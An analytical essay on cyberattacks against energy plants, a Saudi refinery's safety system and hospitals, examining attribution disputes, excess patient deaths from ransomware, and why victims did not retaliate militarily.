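The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its event log after a factory reset. The hackers had damaged the controller they entered through so badly that investigators recovered nothing useful from it, and the staff had erased the logs on the Siemens controllers when they reset them to get the plant running again.

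This matters a lot for whether and when an intrusion leads to retaliation. Suppose the heat had stayed off for several days and elderly residents had died. Investigators would have had far more staff and urgency, but the government might still have believed for a while that a contractor was to blame. Engineers would still have reset the controllers to save lives, and would have been right to do so even if that destroyed evidence. By the time the government learned that it was an attack, the demand for retaliation might have faded, or it might have grown because the public now had someone abroad to blame.

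### Two Russian suspects

On 15 January 2026, less than three weeks after the attacks, Tusk blamed groups linked to Russia's special services. The specialists also linked the attacks to Russia but disagreed about which service was involved. ESET attributed the wiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, the GRU group. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributed the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska instead traced the operation to a cluster known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which has links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

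ESET and CERT Polska relied on different evidence. ESET looked at the malware and the hackers' methods. The wiper resembled one that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, the hackers spread it in a way that Sandworm favours, and ESET knew of no other active group that had recently wiped data at targets in the European Union. CERT Polska focused on the hacked servers and routers from which the attackers had worked. These machines and their traffic largely matched earlier descriptions of Static Tundra's network. CERT Polska also compared the malware with Sandworm's and found some similarities, but too few to attribute it to Sandworm.

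Neither attribution was conclusive. Static Tundra had long shown interest in the energy sector, but nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by it before, and CERT Polska could not rule out that Sandworm had taken some part. ESET acknowledged that Sandworm had usually been covert in Poland, either spying or disguising its attacks as ransomware. ESET also could not see how the hackers first got in. It suggested that another group might have gained access and passed it to Sandworm, as ESET had seen happen in Ukraine earlier in 2025.

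The hackers used a second wiper against the manufacturing company, but its code contained nothing that pointed to a particular group. CERT Polska believes that a large language model wrote much of the code, which included nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. As attackers use AI to write more of their code, investigators will probably have to rely more on evidence from servers, intercepted messages and informants.

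On 13 July 2026 the EU and the United Kingdom blamed Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that CERT Polska's evidence had pointed to the FSB. The official statements do not explain how the governments ruled out the GRU. CERT Polska's August analysis did not attribute the attack on the second plant, although the EU had already blamed Centre 16 for sabotage of heat and power plants, in the plural. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

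Both suspected services were Russian, and for retaliation, confusing them would matter much less than blaming the wrong country. The dispute is still a warning, because competent analysts reached different conclusions even though they had good evidence, months to study it, and no pressure from deaths. If the malware had pointed to one state and the servers to another, a government might have had to decide which state to blame while its citizens were demanding action.

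### Sanctions after six months

The Polish government put its security services on alert and promised a stricter cybersecurity law, but it waited for its allies before responding abroad. The main response came with the July attribution, more than six months after the attacks. That was quick by EU standards. Estonia took almost four years to publicly blame Russia for the intrusions into its ministries.

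The EU sanctioned nine individuals and four entities. In *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls this the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions and the first it adopted in parallel with Britain. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* lists another 24 people and organisations. France said it would summon the Russian ambassador, though mainly over espionage against France. The United States and a dozen allied countries published technical advice about Centre 16's methods.

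Most of these penalties were not for the attack on Poland. The British announcement describes the people on its list as senior GRU figures, operators of password-stealing malware and staff of a pro-Kremlin media company, and identifies none of them as an officer of Centre 16. The governments seem to have used the attack as one of several reasons for a broad package of penalties against Russian hacking and disinformation.

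NATO's governing council condemned Russia as well. In a statement reproduced in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, the council said the allies were prepared to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing", but it did not commit them to doing so or mention Article 5. The Polish foreign ministry was milder still. In the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), the ministry backed the sanctions and spoke of using all available diplomatic tools.

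All of this fits the restraint pattern and extends it to deliberate sabotage of energy equipment in a NATO country. The reaction was weaker than someone might reasonably have expected, before December 2025, to an attack on a heating plant in midwinter. But Polish customers kept their heat and power, so Tusk had good reason to present the outcome as a success for Poland's defences. He could not have done so if 50,000 people had spent New Year's Eve in freezing flats. A leader who has just told the public that the defences worked is in a poor position to call for military retaliation.

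### Why these attacks did not kill

Manual operation probably did the most to limit the harm in Ukraine, where staff in both 2015 and 2016 could bypass the computers and work the equipment by hand. This works well against an attacker who only opens breakers, but it requires enough trained people near the substations. A highly automated company with few field engineers might need days to do what the Ukrainians did in hours. Relying too much on manual recovery is also risky, because the attackers in 2016 tried to disable protective relays, which could have made a quick repair cause damage.

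Short outages are much less dangerous than long ones because a heated building takes time to cool and a hospital with a working generator can manage for a while. The danger grows when the cold lasts for days, pipes freeze and generators run out of fuel. None of the outages in 2015 and 2016 lasted nearly that long. At the second Polish plant, the hackers deliberately locked staff out of the controllers. The interruption may have stayed brief because the staff had working backups of the control programs.

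Spare capacity protected the Polish grid from the loss of 30 wind and solar farms, but it would protect less against a larger attack. The same weaknesses exist at many sites, and the hackers had automated at least part of their work. Dragos warns that similar access to more sites at once, or better knowledge of each site's setup, could affect operations. District heating has less of this kind of protection because a network usually depends on a few nearby plants, while a national grid can bring in electricity from elsewhere.

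Several attacks failed for technical reasons. The relay component did not work in 2016, defenders stopped Industroyer2 in 2022, and security software blocked the wiper at the large Polish plant. At the second plant, the attackers made the ordinary mistake of trying to reach some of the motor controls through the wrong network port. These failures give little reason for confidence about the future, because attackers can correct them. The hackers in Poland were already revising their wiper on the afternoon of the attack.

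It is harder to say how much the attackers held back by choice. In 2015 they controlled the systems of three companies but did little lasting damage to the grid. At the second Polish plant they stopped the turbine, and there is no sign that they tried to run it until it broke. Both facts are equally consistent with attackers who wanted to send a warning without killing anyone and with attackers who did not know how to do more.

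The timing suggests that the attackers were at least willing to put lives at risk. The outages of 2015 and 2016 and the attacks on Poland all took place in December. In freezing weather, hackers shut down part of the second Polish plant, a heating plant, and then tried to stop the staff from restarting it. The hackers could not have been sure that nobody would die, even if they expected the staff to succeed or knew that the plant could keep supplying heat without the turbine.

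## Malware that wrecked machinery or disabled safety systems

The attacks on Ukraine and Poland did most of their damage to control equipment, which staff could reset or replace. Other intrusions have gone further. Malware destroyed centrifuges in Iran, hackers badly damaged a German steel mill, and a group that attacked an Iranian steelworks published a video of the fire it said it had started. In 2017 hackers used malware called Triton to reprogram controllers that protected a Saudi petrochemical complex from explosions. No public account reports a death in any of these cases, but the Saudi attack could have killed many people at once.

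### What a safety system does

A petrochemical plant heats flammable liquids and gases, often under high pressure. Its main control system keeps the process within limits by continually adjusting valves, pumps and burners. A separate safety system mostly monitors the process, but it can stop it without human approval. E&E News, an energy news service that reconstructed the Saudi case in 2019, compares the safety system to a household circuit breaker.

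The safety controllers at the Saudi plant covered tasks such as burner management and sulphur recovery, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Burner management stops fuel from flowing into a furnace whose flame has gone out, where it could collect and explode. Sulphur recovery handles hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill within minutes at high concentrations.

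An attacker who controls both a plant's main control system and its safety system is much more dangerous than one who controls only the safety system. Suppose some part of the plant gets into a dangerous state once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. The plant should then have a serious accident about once in 10,000 years. If a hacker disables the safety system, that becomes once in ten years. This greatly increases the danger to the plant, but it isn't much use as a weapon because the hacker still has to wait for something to go wrong. A hacker who also controls the main system can cause the dangerous state and choose the day it happens.

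In Dark Reading's *US Treasury Sanctions Russian Institution Linked to Triton Malware*, Nathan Brubaker, an analyst at the security firm Mandiant, described how the hackers could use the main controls to create an unsafe state and then let it continue. Disaster would not be certain, because refineries also have mechanical relief valves that malware cannot reprogram, and operators might notice the problem in time. The malware used near Kyiv in 2016 similarly targeted protective relays, but this kind of attack is much more dangerous at a refinery full of pressurised gas.

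### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a large refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, founded by the state oil company Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. Hackers were in its office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). They had entered through a badly configured firewall, and they then reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

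On 2 June one of those controllers shut down, and the refinery stopped for a week. Specialists from its French manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and took it back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The hackers remained in the network for another two months.

The attackers installed a newer version of the malware, which spread to other controllers within hours. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers began an emergency shutdown. Engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant.

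The controllers tripped because Triton had bugs. Each controller has several processors that should be running the same program, and it checks them against each other. After the hackers changed the code, that check failed. A controller cannot determine which processor is right when they disagree, so its designers made it stop the plant, which engineers call failing safe. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) credits the automatic shutdown and the discovery of the malware with keeping the attack from reaching its full capabilities. Good design and the hackers' mistakes both helped protect the plant, since a version of Triton without the bugs might have stayed in place unnoticed.

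The cost of the August shutdown is unclear. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown of ten days and estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a complete shutdown, because it is less than an hour's sales. According to E&E News, the company sells more than $9 billion worth of products a year, or about $25 million a day. Perhaps only part of the complex stopped, as E&E News reports, or the estimate leaves out most of the loss.

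After the second shutdown, engineers searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and workstations that should have been isolated from it. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which found the files that researchers later named Triton, along with much other malware. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the investigation, recalled a "state of panic" at the plant. At first nobody could rule out a malicious employee. The investigators also worried that the hackers had left behind something that would activate once the hackers lost their connection.

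The hackers noticed the investigation and deleted Triton from the workstations. When the company tightened its login procedures, they found a way to intercept the new security codes. The company hired the American security firm FireEye, Mandiant's parent at the time, to remove the hackers. They later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded to the shutdown.

Idaho National Laboratory counts 14 signs of the intrusion that staff had a relatively good chance of spotting in the three months before the August shutdown, though that judgment is easier to make in hindsight. The engineers in June blamed an ordinary fault, as the staff of the second Polish heat plant would eight years later. If the first visible sign had been an explosion, investigators might well have started by looking for an ordinary cause too. Refineries sometimes explode by accident, as one in Texas City did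 in 2005, killing 15 people.

### What the attackers wanted

The evidence is much stronger for what Triton could do than for what the hackers planned to do with it. Everyone The New York Times interviewed thought the hackers probably wanted to set off an explosion that would have caused casualties, according to an AFP report in Radio Farda's *Hackers Tried To Cause Saudi Petrochemical Plant Blast* (2018). The British government later took a similar view. In explaining its sanctions, it cited evidence that the hackers were attempting "a highly dangerous physical consequence" when they accidentally shut the plant down, according to the Isle of Man Government's *Financial Sanctions* (2022).

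FireEye was more cautious, and in December 2017 had only moderate confidence that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage, as quoted in Security Affairs' *New Triton malware detected in attacks against a Critical Infrastructure operator*. Sources told E&E News that the hackers seemed to want lasting access so that they could strike at the right moment. Some observers suspected that the hackers were mainly using Petro Rabigh to practise before moving on to more important targets.

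The hackers' later behaviour fits fairly well with the idea that they were practising. Prosecutors allege that between February and July 2018 the same conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active, researchers warn* reports that FireEye also found the group in a second critical facility.

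The hackers seem somewhat more likely to have been preparing for a later attack than trying to blow up the plant that August. Both shutdowns happened soon after they installed the malware, and no public account describes them pushing the process into a dangerous state. But they were willing to risk killing people. After the June shutdown they had good reason to suspect that their code was faulty, yet they installed more of it on equipment that protected people's lives. They also had little use for control of a safety system unless they wanted the option of causing a disaster.

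### From Iran to a Moscow institute

When FireEye and Dragos made the Triton malware public in December 2017, neither said who was behind it. Within days, another security firm, CyberX, blamed Iran (Paganini, 2017, *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*). Phil Neray of CyberX told eWeek that Saudi Arabia was the likely target, "which would indicate Iran as the likely attacker".

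Iran was a reasonable suspect. It was a bitter rival of Saudi Arabia, and US intelligence sources had blamed it for the 2012 Shamoon attack on Saudi Aramco. Evidence also emerged during FireEye's investigation that a group linked to the Iranian government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. The main technical reason for doubt was that Iranian hackers had little record of breaking into complicated industrial systems.

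Russia had less obvious reason to attack. Its relations with Saudi Arabia were improving, and King Salman visited Moscow two months after the August shutdown. Yet on 23 October 2018, nearly 15 months after the shutdown, FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state-owned laboratory in Moscow. FireEye might have kept the analysis private for longer if a German newspaper had not obtained a copy.

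FireEye's evidence included an internet address registered to the institute that someone had used to support the intrusion, scout other targets and follow news about Triton. A user name left in a file also pointed to a man who had been a professor there, according to an old social media profile. The hackers' working hours matched Moscow time, and some of their files had Russian names.

FireEye had high confidence that the institute had supported the intrusion, but no specific evidence of who had written Triton. It could not rule out that employees had acted without permission, though they would have had to run a risky operation from the institute's network for years without anyone there noticing. In *Was the Triton Malware Attack Russian in Origin?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018) called Iranian responsibility the "conventional story" and said he did not know whether Russia was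 to blame instead. He thought the new evidence looked pretty good, but said FireEye tended to blame Russia for all sorts of things.

Governments took even longer. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute exactly two years after FireEye's report, and the Russian embassy replied that Russia did not conduct offensive cyber operations (RFE/RL, *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*). A grand jury indicted one of the institute's programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice made the charges public on 24 March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The charges include attempting to damage an energy facility, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

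Britain sanctioned the institute on the same day. Foreign Secretary Liz Truss said in the UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents* that Russia's targeting of critical infrastructure showed Putin was "prepared to risk lives". A week later the United States sanctioned Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders.

The public accusations became firmer over time without a matching increase in public evidence. FireEye had left open who wrote the malware. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* states flatly that the institute developed it. It also says the hackers got in by phishing (tricking someone with a fake message), whereas Idaho National Laboratory and E&E News describe a badly configured firewall. The Treasury may have had secret intelligence on both points. A government that wanted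 to use force would probably have to show more evidence than this to persuade sceptical allies.

### Why the response to Triton was mild

Saudi Arabia does not seem to have responded publicly to the Triton attack on its refinery. The Council on Foreign Relations' database of cyber incidents lists the Saudi government's reaction as "unknown". The sanctions and charges came from the United States and Britain. John Hultquist of Mandiant saw the charges largely as a signal, saying in Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* that they had "let them know that we know who they are".

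The case is decent evidence that governments do not treat the mere ability to cause a massacre as a reason for military force, even if the attacker got that ability by sabotaging a safety system. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to an actual massacre. Nobody died, and a local news outlet reported nothing worse than a "brief outage". By the time anyone publicly blamed Russia, the plant had been running again for over a year. Saudi Arabia also had a relationship with Moscow to protect. These circumstances would have made restraint easy even for a government willing to retaliate for deaths.

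Triton is probably the best real example of how a lethal intrusion could lead to retaliation against the wrong country. If the refinery had exploded that August and killed dozens of workers, Iran would have been the obvious suspect once investigators realised that hackers were responsible. Saudi Arabia had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2016 and was fighting an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Investigators would even have found real traces of Iranian hackers in the right network, although those hackers had apparently done something else. With dozens dead, foreign intelligence services would surely have worked faster and might have corrected the mistake within weeks, but retaliation could have come first.

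### Wrecked centrifuges and furnaces

Stuxnet is the best documented case of malware destroying machinery. It attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its isotopes. While showing the operators normal readings, the malware changed the machines' speed until they broke. Outside analysts estimated from international inspectors' reports that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran admitted only to limited damage.

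The evidence for the attack itself is strong because the malware spread beyond Natanz, and researchers around the world could then analyze it to work out which equipment it targeted and what it was meant to do. The United States and Israel have never officially acknowledged their role, though few people doubt it.

Iran did not respond with military force, but it spent more on its own hackers. People often interpret two of the hackers' later campaigns, Shamoon and one that flooded American banks' websites with traffic, as reprisals. If they were, they were much less physical than the original attack.

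The link to Shamoon is uncertain, however. Federal Times' *Iran's cyber strategy* notes that the Shamoon attack of August 2012 followed a cyberattack that April on Kharg Island, Iran's most important oil terminal. Iran may have been responding to that more recent attack, which would explain why it chose an oil company. The people who claimed responsibility for Shamoon gave another reason, accusing the Saudi royal family of crimes against humanity. It is also unclear why Iran's reply was mild. Iran may have chosen to hold back, or its hackers may not have known how to wreck an American factory.

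Much less is known about the attack on the German steel mill. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said in its annual report for 2014 that hackers had used deceptive emails to enter the mill's office network and had then reached its production network. Parts of the control system failed, staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage.

The agency is a credible source, but its short summary did not identify the plant or the attackers, and outsiders have had no way to check the details. It is also unclear whether the hackers meant to damage the furnace. They may have been stealing information and broken something by accident. With no public suspect, Germany had nobody to retaliate against, so the case provides almost no evidence about restraint.

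In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow publicly claimed to have attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published what looked like security camera footage from one of them, Khuzestan Steel. In the video, workers leave the area, then a machine spills molten steel and a fire breaks out. The group said it had acted carefully to protect innocent people. Many observers suspected Israel, which did not claim responsibility.

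Khuzestan Steel acknowledged a cyberattack but said the company had prevented damage to its production lines. Both sides had reason to exaggerate, the company to look well defended and the hackers to look powerful and humane. The footage is fairly persuasive evidence of a fire, though it cannot prove how the fire started or how much it cost. Iran did not openly retaliate with force.

If the hackers were watching the cameras and waiting for the workers to leave, this is one of the few cases in which attackers visibly tried to avoid killing anyone. It would suggest that some attackers believe deaths would change how the victim responds, or at least how the rest of the world sees them. But the claim deserves some suspicion, because a camera shows only part of a steelworks and hackers can't control where a fire spreads or who comes to put it out. If someone had died, a few foreign lawyers might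 have given the group credit for its good intentions, but probably not many Iranians would have.

### Why destruction did not lead to war

Cyberattacks have deliberately caused physical destruction several times without leading directly to open war. Israel and the United States did later fight Iran openly, but years afterwards and not because of Stuxnet or a fire at a steelworks. Since these attacks did physical damage, the lack of open war cannot be explained simply by governments seeing all cyberattacks as a kind of spying.

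Secrecy explains part of the restraint. Iran could not retaliate for Stuxnet while its engineers thought their centrifuges were faulty, and the Saudis could not retaliate for Triton in June 2017 because they did not know about it. But such attacks usually become public. Stuxnet became world news in 2010, and Predatory Sparrow published a video of its own attack. Iran did not respond to either with open military force.

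Deniability lasts longer, though it does not prevent a victim from drawing conclusions. Iran blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet without waiting for a confession. Deniability mainly gives a government that does not want a war an excuse not to retaliate. It can say that it is still investigating, and its public has no admission to be angry about, though a government that wants to retaliate can ignore the denial.

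The limited damage seems to be the main reason the victims held back. Each attack hit a few industrial sites, and the victim could live with the loss. This explanation is plausible because it fits every case, but it can't be tested because no similar attack has caused severe losses. Iran's caution may also have had little to do with malware. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran did not start a war over that either. It faced two much stronger militaries and might have held back whatever weapon they had used.

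A refinery explosion that killed fifty people would be severe and hard to keep quiet. Deniability would be the only safeguard left, and it would be a poor one if the public already suspected someone.

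## Hospital ransomware and patient deaths

Ransomware in hospitals has probably killed more people than all cyberattacks on power grids and factories combined. But the patients die one at a time, usually of the illness they came in with, and it is rarely clear whether working computers would have saved them.

### Deaths in Düsseldorf, Alabama and London

On 10 September 2020, staff at Düsseldorf University Hospital discovered ransomware on their network. It had corrupted 30 servers, and the hospital stopped admitting new patients, according to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case file from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE. The next day, an ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, The Local reported. She died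 shortly afterwards.

The hackers had apparently meant to extort the affiliated university, to which they had addressed their ransom note. When the police told them they had hit a hospital, they handed over the decryption key and disappeared. Decrypting the data still took nearly two weeks. Prosecutors in Cologne opened a negligent homicide investigation, and DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* reported that the state justice ministry had suggested the delay had killed the patient.

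To convict anyone, the prosecutors would have had to show that the delay made a difference. After two months they decided that it had not. The chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, said the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome" (quoted in Pressman, 2020, *Fact check*). Many people never heard about this correction. Microsoft cited the death in a blog post within days of it. In September 2026, the medical review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) still cited news reports that the delay had caused a death.

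The evidence of harm is stronger in the case of Nicko Silar, who was born at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, on 17 July 2019, during a ransomware attack. Staff normally followed babies' heart rates on a large screen at the nurses' station as well as in the delivery room, but because of the attack fewer people were watching. Schneier's *A Death Due to Ransomware* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of text messages in which the obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell, told the nurse manager that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the readings. She added, "This was preventable." The baby had severe brain injuries and died after months of intensive care.

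The mother, Teiranni Kidd, sued the hospital, claiming it had not disclosed that the attack had crippled its computers, according to the Associated Press' *Suit Blames Baby's Death on Cyberattack at Alabama Hospital* (2021). The hospital said any blame lay with the doctor, who had known about the attack, and the doctor denied doing anything to hurt the baby, the Associated Press also reported. The two sides settled in April 2024, but Kidd later asked a court to enforce the settlement because she had not been paid, according to This Week Health's *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*. The settlement involved no ruling on what caused the death. Parnell's messages are good evidence that the missing readings mattered, but a court might also have asked why nobody in the delivery room raised the alarm.

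On 3 June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Hospitals cancelled more than a thousand operations, according to Patient Safety Learning, and Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack* notes that the trust did not identify the other factors. Claims Journal (2025) describes the case as the first known one in which health officials publicly confirmed a link between a cyberattack and a patient's death.

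### Why a contributing factor is not a cause

Some reports of the London death went further than the trust had. heise online's *England*, for example, called the death "directly attributable" to the delay. A contributing factor is a weaker finding than a cause, because it only has to have made the death more likely, and one death can have several. Courts usually decide whether something caused a death by asking whether the person would have lived without it.

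Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying if a blood result arrives on time and a 75% chance if it arrives six hours late. Of every 75 patients who die after a late result, 60 would have died anyway, so there is only a one in five chance that the delay made the difference for any particular patient who died. A prosecutor would struggle to win a conviction for any of the 75 deaths, even though a hospital could truthfully list the delay as a contributing factor in all of them.

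The delay in this example still killed 15 out of every 100 people, but researchers can detect these excess deaths only by comparing large groups of patients.

### Counting excess deaths in American hospitals

The best estimate comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* by health economists Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), which links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier version by McGlave and colleagues describes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

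The economists focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. Hospitals under attack turn ambulances away, so the patients who arrive during an attack may be healthier or sicker than usual, and their death rate would then change even if their care did not. Patients already in hospital had arrived before anyone knew about the attack, so it did not affect which of them were admitted.

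The economists measured the difference in death rates between patients who were in hospital when the attack began and patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. People in hospital on any given day are sicker on average than those who have recently left, partly because sicker people stay longer, so the economists also measured this difference over the same dates at hospitals that were not under attack. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the effect of the attack, provided that nothing else changed at the attacked hospitals at that moment.

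Neprash and colleagues used two sets of comparison hospitals: similar hospitals in other parts of the same state, and hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. The later victims are a useful comparison because they presumably had much the same weaknesses and differed mainly in when they were attacked. The researchers found that neither a hospital's death rate nor its mix of patients in the week before an attack predicted when the attack would come.

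In-hospital mortality rose by 34% measured against the first comparison group and 38% against the second. Most patients survive a hospital stay, so these increases amount to a fairly small number of extra deaths. Straw and colleagues cite the paper's count of 69 to 76 extra Medicare deaths over the six years, or about one a month. Dividing that count by the increase in the death rate implies that about 5,430 Medicare patients were in the hospitals when the attacks began.

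| | Compared with same-state hospitals | Compared with later-attacked hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline death rate | 3.74% | 3.64% |
| Increase during an attack | 1.27 percentage points | 1.40 percentage points |
| Relative increase | 34% | 38% |
| Deaths expected among 5,430 patients | 203 | 198 |
| Excess deaths | 69 | 76 |

With the first comparison group, about 272 patients would have died instead of 203. On these figures, the chance that the attack caused any particular death among the 272 is about one in four, which is far too low to satisfy a court.

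The percentages probably exaggerate the effect a little, because the baseline death rate includes many less ill patients who had already left hospital. At the same-state comparison hospitals, patients still in hospital died about 2.8 percentage points more often than the others, before any adjustment for how ill people were. An increase of 1.27 points is closer to a fifth of their higher death rate than a third. This does not change the number of excess deaths, but it lowers the estimated chance that any particular patient who died would have survived without the attack.

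### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate of 69 deaths is imprecise, as the paper's standard error implies a range of roughly 20 to 115. Even the lower end is above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The size of the increase also depends on the method. In the earlier version, McGlave and colleagues found an increase of only 0.77 points when they compared attacked hospitals with others in the same state, and a result that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The final version matched the comparison hospitals more closely, which was a reasonable improvement, and found a larger and clearer effect. But the estimate rose by more than half between the two versions, so it is not very precise.

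McGlave and colleagues also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died during an attack may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway. Or the longer period may include so many unrelated deaths that an increase of this size is hidden. If the first explanation is right, the attacks shortened those patients' lives by weeks rather than years.

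Other results support the view that the attacks themselves killed people. In the earlier version, mortality rose more in the 31 attacks that had led to reports of ambulance diversions or delayed care, by between 1.28 and 1.87 points, as would be expected if disruption caused the deaths. The final estimate also barely changes when the two largest attacks are excluded, so it does not depend on one unusual hospital chain.

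There are also plausible ways for a hospital cyberattack to kill a patient. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and searched health forums on Reddit for accounts of these attacks. One clinician described a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test that helps diagnose heart attacks. Others described patients who died while staff with broken pagers could not reach the colleagues they needed. Such posts are hard to verify, but official reports also have gaps. Some staff said managers had discouraged them from reporting problems, and an attack can disable the reporting system.

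The true number of deaths is probably higher than the Medicare count, which leaves out younger patients, older people with private Medicare plans, and anyone admitted after the attack began. The count would also miss deaths that came years later because an attack interrupted cancer treatment. Straw and colleagues describe five cancer patients in Ireland whose radiotherapy stopped during a 2021 attack on the health service, which gave their tumours time to grow back.

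### Emergency departments nearby

When a hospital turns patients away, they have to go elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,857 visits to two emergency departments in San Diego around the time ransomware hit four other hospitals in the county in May 2021. It compares the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks that followed.

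During the attack, daily visits rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of people who left before seeing a clinician more than doubled, from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes also more than doubled, from 22 to 47, because some of the attacked hospitals were stroke centres. Yet stroke patients did not wait longer for a brain scan, which suggests that staff protected the most urgent care.

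The researchers did not measure deaths. They also had no comparison group, so the season or the pandemic may explain part of the increase. But a 35% increase in ambulances within a month is unlikely to be just a coincidence.

The evidence on deaths at neighbouring hospitals is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in mortality among patients already admitted to them. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests outside hospital, which found that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. Both results could be right, because a delay of minutes can be fatal in a cardiac arrest, while most patients can wait a little longer without dying. Cardiac arrests are also rare enough that a few patients can change the percentage a lot.

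### WannaCry in England

WannaCry is the main test of whether a state-backed attack on hospitals killed people. The malware reached England's National Health Service on 12 May 2017. It infected 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, and disrupted another 46. Five of the infected trusts diverted ambulances. That evening, a security researcher found a way to stop the malware from spreading, but the disruption lasted about a week.

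*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with the rest of the April to June period. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients and cancelled around 13,500 outpatient appointments. Deaths did not change significantly. England's emergency departments recorded 310 deaths that week, about 11 fewer than expected.

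The study cannot show that WannaCry killed nobody, though people often cite it as evidence of this. It counted only deaths in emergency departments, whereas the American estimate covers patients who had already been admitted. An average trust also had only about 0.3 emergency department deaths a day, and the margin of error for infected trusts reached 0.1 extra deaths a day. The study could therefore have missed even an increase of about a third, similar to the American one.

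*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* offers weak evidence to the contrary. It reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher in 2017. On the usual scale, 100 means as many deaths as expected, so this would be about 7% more deaths over the year. For one week of disruption to cause that, nearly five times as many people as usual would have had to die that week, an increase that would have been noticed. More likely, the hospitals with outdated computers also had other problems that raised their mortality.

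WannaCry may have killed some patients, but probably not many. The attack was short, and most of the cancelled care was not urgent. However, the cancellations included at least 139 urgent appointments for people who might have had cancer.

### Why no international crisis followed

If the American estimate is roughly right, ransomware killed dozens of people in the United States within six years. These deaths caused no crisis with any foreign government, whereas a bomb that killed as many people would have dominated the news for months, and the government would have searched for whoever sent it.

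Governments probably didn't respond to these deaths mainly because nobody knew about them. The 69 to 76 deaths work out at about one per attack, among patients who were already seriously ill, and no hospital would notice one extra death in a bad week. The attacks took place between 2016 and 2021, but the final paper came out in 2026, when nobody expected a president to respond to an attack from 2018.

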